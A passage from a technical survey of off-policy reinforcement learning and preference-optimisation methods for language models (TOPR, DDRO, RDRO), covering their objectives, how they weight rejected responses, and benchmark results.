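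Marek and Ryabinin explain the reversal by splitting the average update into two parts: the covariance between reward and score function, and the mean reward times the average score function. The second part pulls the model towards whatever generated the data. This is ordinary imitation if that source is fixed, but errors build up if the source is a flawed copy that receives the model's new weights after every step. They remove the pull by subtracting the average score function at each token, so that adding a constant to the rewards no longer changes the average update.

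Even with this correction, the push on rejected responses does not weaken over time. In the example with rewards of (1, −1, −1), the corrected step is (0.32, −0.16, −0.16) whatever the current policy is, so on fixed data it would lower B's logit by the same amount at every step. Marek and Ryabinin designed the method for fresh data and did not study the offline problem further.

### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

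Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) treats good and bad responses differently. For a response y from the behaviour policy, the update is

r s(y) if r ≥ 0, and min(u, 1) r s(y) if r < 0

Good responses get the fine-tuning update without an importance weight, so the update stays strong even when they are improbable. Bad responses keep their importance weight, capped at 1.

In the example, the average TOPR step is (0.36, −0.12, −0.24), three quarters of the true gradient. Without any ratios, the step is (0.44, −0.28, −0.16), which pushes B down more than C even though the policy now produces C twice as often as B.

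When a bad response has a ratio u below 1, TOPR's objective includes its exact contribution to expected reward. When u exceeds 1, the truncated objective uses 1 + log u instead, which understates the harm. The objective is therefore a lower bound on expected reward as long as no bad response has become more probable than in the data. For bad responses, matching expected reward exactly conflicts with stable training only when u is above 1, because the exact weights then have no upper limit and can produce very large gradients.

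*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* proves that this objective has a finite upper limit, but that the limit disappears if bad responses keep any fixed minimum weight, however small. Giving rejected responses a smaller fixed weight would therefore only delay the problem in REINFORCE.

In the main experiment, the researchers sampled 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from Llama 3 8B and trained the model on them in one pass. The reward was +1 for correct solutions and −1 for wrong ones, with no baseline or KL penalty. REINFORCE without importance ratios improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer. PPO made little progress because most responses soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better than both but remained well below TOPR. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but much less accurate than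 TOPR.

Untruncated importance weights performed as well as TOPR under the default settings, although their gradients grew as training moved away from the data. The researchers then raised the share of wrong solutions from about a third to 60% and loosened the limit on gradient size from 1 to 100. TOPR still improved on the starting model, but training with untruncated weights made the model worse, raising the share of its solutions that were "bad reasonings" from 12% to 31%. The tighter limit on gradient size had evidently hidden much of the instability.

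The balance of correct and wrong solutions also matters. With a baseline c, correct solutions have weight 1 − c and wrong ones 1 + c. On two datasets, with 10% and 50% correct solutions, TOPR did best when correct solutions made up about 10–20% of the total weight. For the 50% dataset, this means a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, although the mean reward is 0. Asymmetric REINFORCE instead requires a baseline below the mean reward. A high baseline is less dangerous in TOPR because the push on wrong solutions fades.

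When correct solutions had little weight, TOPR also outperformed a version that truncates the ratio for both good and bad responses. But that version reached slightly higher peak accuracy, so dropping the ratio for good responses seems to make training more robust without raising peak accuracy.

The researchers also repeated sampling and training over several rounds. Keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the dataset with wrong ones raised GSM8K accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. Separately, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to MATH problems. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, and the share of unreadable judgements fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. Weighting a majority vote among 32 solutions by the trained judge's verdicts raised the vote's accuracy from 55.5% to 61.5%.

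*Let It Flow* (2025) reports using TOPR's asymmetric rule as the starting point for training an agent called ROME. Other work suggests that updates can be limited without a ratio. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the importance ratio did not harm stability, but removing the limit on policy change could cause collapse. The paper's method sets that limit using only the current policy's probabilities. It matched GRPO's peak performance where GRPO was stable and cut training time by about 18% on average.

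### Direct density ratio optimisation

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, do not assign rewards at all. Their method, DDRO, uses responses that people have individually labelled good or bad. Its target is p⁺, the distribution of good responses. They assume that the reference policy is a mixture of good and bad responses:

π_ref = t p⁺ + (1 − t) p⁻

Here t is the share of good responses, which must be the same for every prompt. Under this assumption, any policy π_θ proposed for p⁺ implies an estimate of p⁻, namely (π_ref − tπ_θ)/(1 − t). Training fits π_θ to the good responses and the implied estimate to the bad ones. With t = ½ and without a KL penalty, the loss is, up to a constant,

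−(average of log ρ over good responses) − (average of log(2 − ρ) over bad responses)

where ρ is the ratio to the reference policy. The factor on a bad response is ρ/(2 − ρ). For small ρ it fades in proportion to the ratio, as in the policy gradient. As ρ approaches 2, it grows without limit. The mixture cannot produce a ratio above 2, because a response cannot be more than twice as common among the good half as in the whole. But a model in training can approach or exceed that limit, and Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient. They suppressed the spikes by applying log σ to each response's loss, which changes the factor to ρ/(4 − ρ) when t = ½.

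DDRO's main guarantee is statistical consistency. If the model can represent p⁺ and the ratios stay within a bounded range, the trained policy converges to p⁺ as the amount of data grows. This guarantee does not assume a Bradley–Terry model, so it also covers cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

However, p⁺ does not maximise expected reward. Suppose a bandit's left arm succeeds 25% of the time and its right arm 75%, and the reference policy chooses each equally often. Three quarters of the successes then come from the right arm, so DDRO converges to choosing it 75% of the time, as does plain fine-tuning on the successes. Always choosing the right arm would earn a higher expected reward. Bad responses can help DDRO estimate p⁺ from limited data, but they do not change the policy it converges to.

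The guarantee also does not cover the smoothed loss that Higuchi and Suzuki used in their experiments. In this bandit, minimising that loss leads to a policy that always chooses the right arm. That policy earns more reward but is not p⁺.

They trained three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B on public preference data, and used Llama 3 70B to judge the answers on AlpacaEval. With single labels, they compared DDRO with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), another method that does not need pairs. The table gives win rates in per cent:

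| Data and method | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired data, DPO | 57.9 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 55.6 |
| Same data split up, DDRO | 66.1 | 67.0 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Single labels, KTO | 73.6 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 66.4 |
| Single labels, DDRO | 58.4 | 57.4 | 59.9 | 52.8 |

DDRO beat DPO by 4 to 8 points without using the pairing. Higuchi and Suzuki describe KTO as slightly better on the single labels, but it led by about 14 points or more. KTO's learning rate was ten times DDRO's, which may explain part of that lead. DDRO and DPO differed little on four other benchmarks. Some of the comparisons were uninformative because the Pythia models were too weak, solving at most 3% of GSM8K problems.

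### Bounding the ratio

In April 2026, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, proposed a version that keeps the guarantee without the extra smoothing. DDRO estimates p⁻/p⁺, which can be arbitrarily large. Relative density ratio optimisation (RDRO) estimates p⁺/π_ref instead. Writing α for the share of good responses, this ratio cannot exceed 1/α under the mixture assumption. The loss is

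- (1 + α) log(1 + ρ) − log ρ for a good response
- (1 − α) log(1 + ρ) for a bad response

The push on a good response falls to zero when ρ reaches 1/α and reverses beyond that point. The factor on a bad response is (1 − α)ρ/(1 + ρ), which never exceeds 1 − α. With α and t both equal to ½, the factors on a bad response are:

| Rejected ratio | DDRO, original | DDRO, smoothed | RDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
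| 2 | Unlimited | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

RDRO also converges to p⁺, so it would choose the right arm of the bandit 75% of the time. Takahashi and colleagues prove an error bound for RDRO that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, like DDRO's, but has a much smaller constant. DDRO's constant contains 1/m², where m is the smallest probability that p⁺ gives to any good response. For long responses, m is so small that DDRO's bound is useless.

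The proof of the new bound measures the model's flexibility by its response probabilities, but the loss depends on those probabilities divided by π_ref. The proof leaves out the factor of 1/π_ref, which is very large because π_ref is also tiny for long responses. So neither bound indicates how much data a real language model needs.

Takahashi and colleagues trained four models with three random seeds each. One dataset had a single labelled response per prompt, and the other had one good and one bad response per prompt. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates in per cent. DDRO refers to the smoothed version throughout.

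| Data and method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single responses, KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Single responses, DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| Single responses, RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| Both responses, DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Both responses, RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Both responses, DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

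RDRO's clearest gains were on single responses with the Llama models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the larger Llama model scored 70.1% after RDRO, 61.5% after DDRO and 19.0% after KTO. With both responses available, RDRO and DDRO performed about equally. DPO, which also used the pairing, did better on the Qwen models and worse on the Llama models.

The real datasets do not satisfy the mixture assumption exactly, because the share of good responses varies between prompts and other models wrote the responses. However, RDRO was not very sensitive to α, and on single responses it beat DDRO at every value tested.

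RDRO had larger gradients than smoothed DDRO, so it was less stable by that measure. Takahashi and colleagues argue that stability should instead mean avoiding gradient explosions and large departures from the reference policy. In the run they examined, smoothed DDRO had small gradients but changed the probabilities of both good and bad responses much more than RDRO did.
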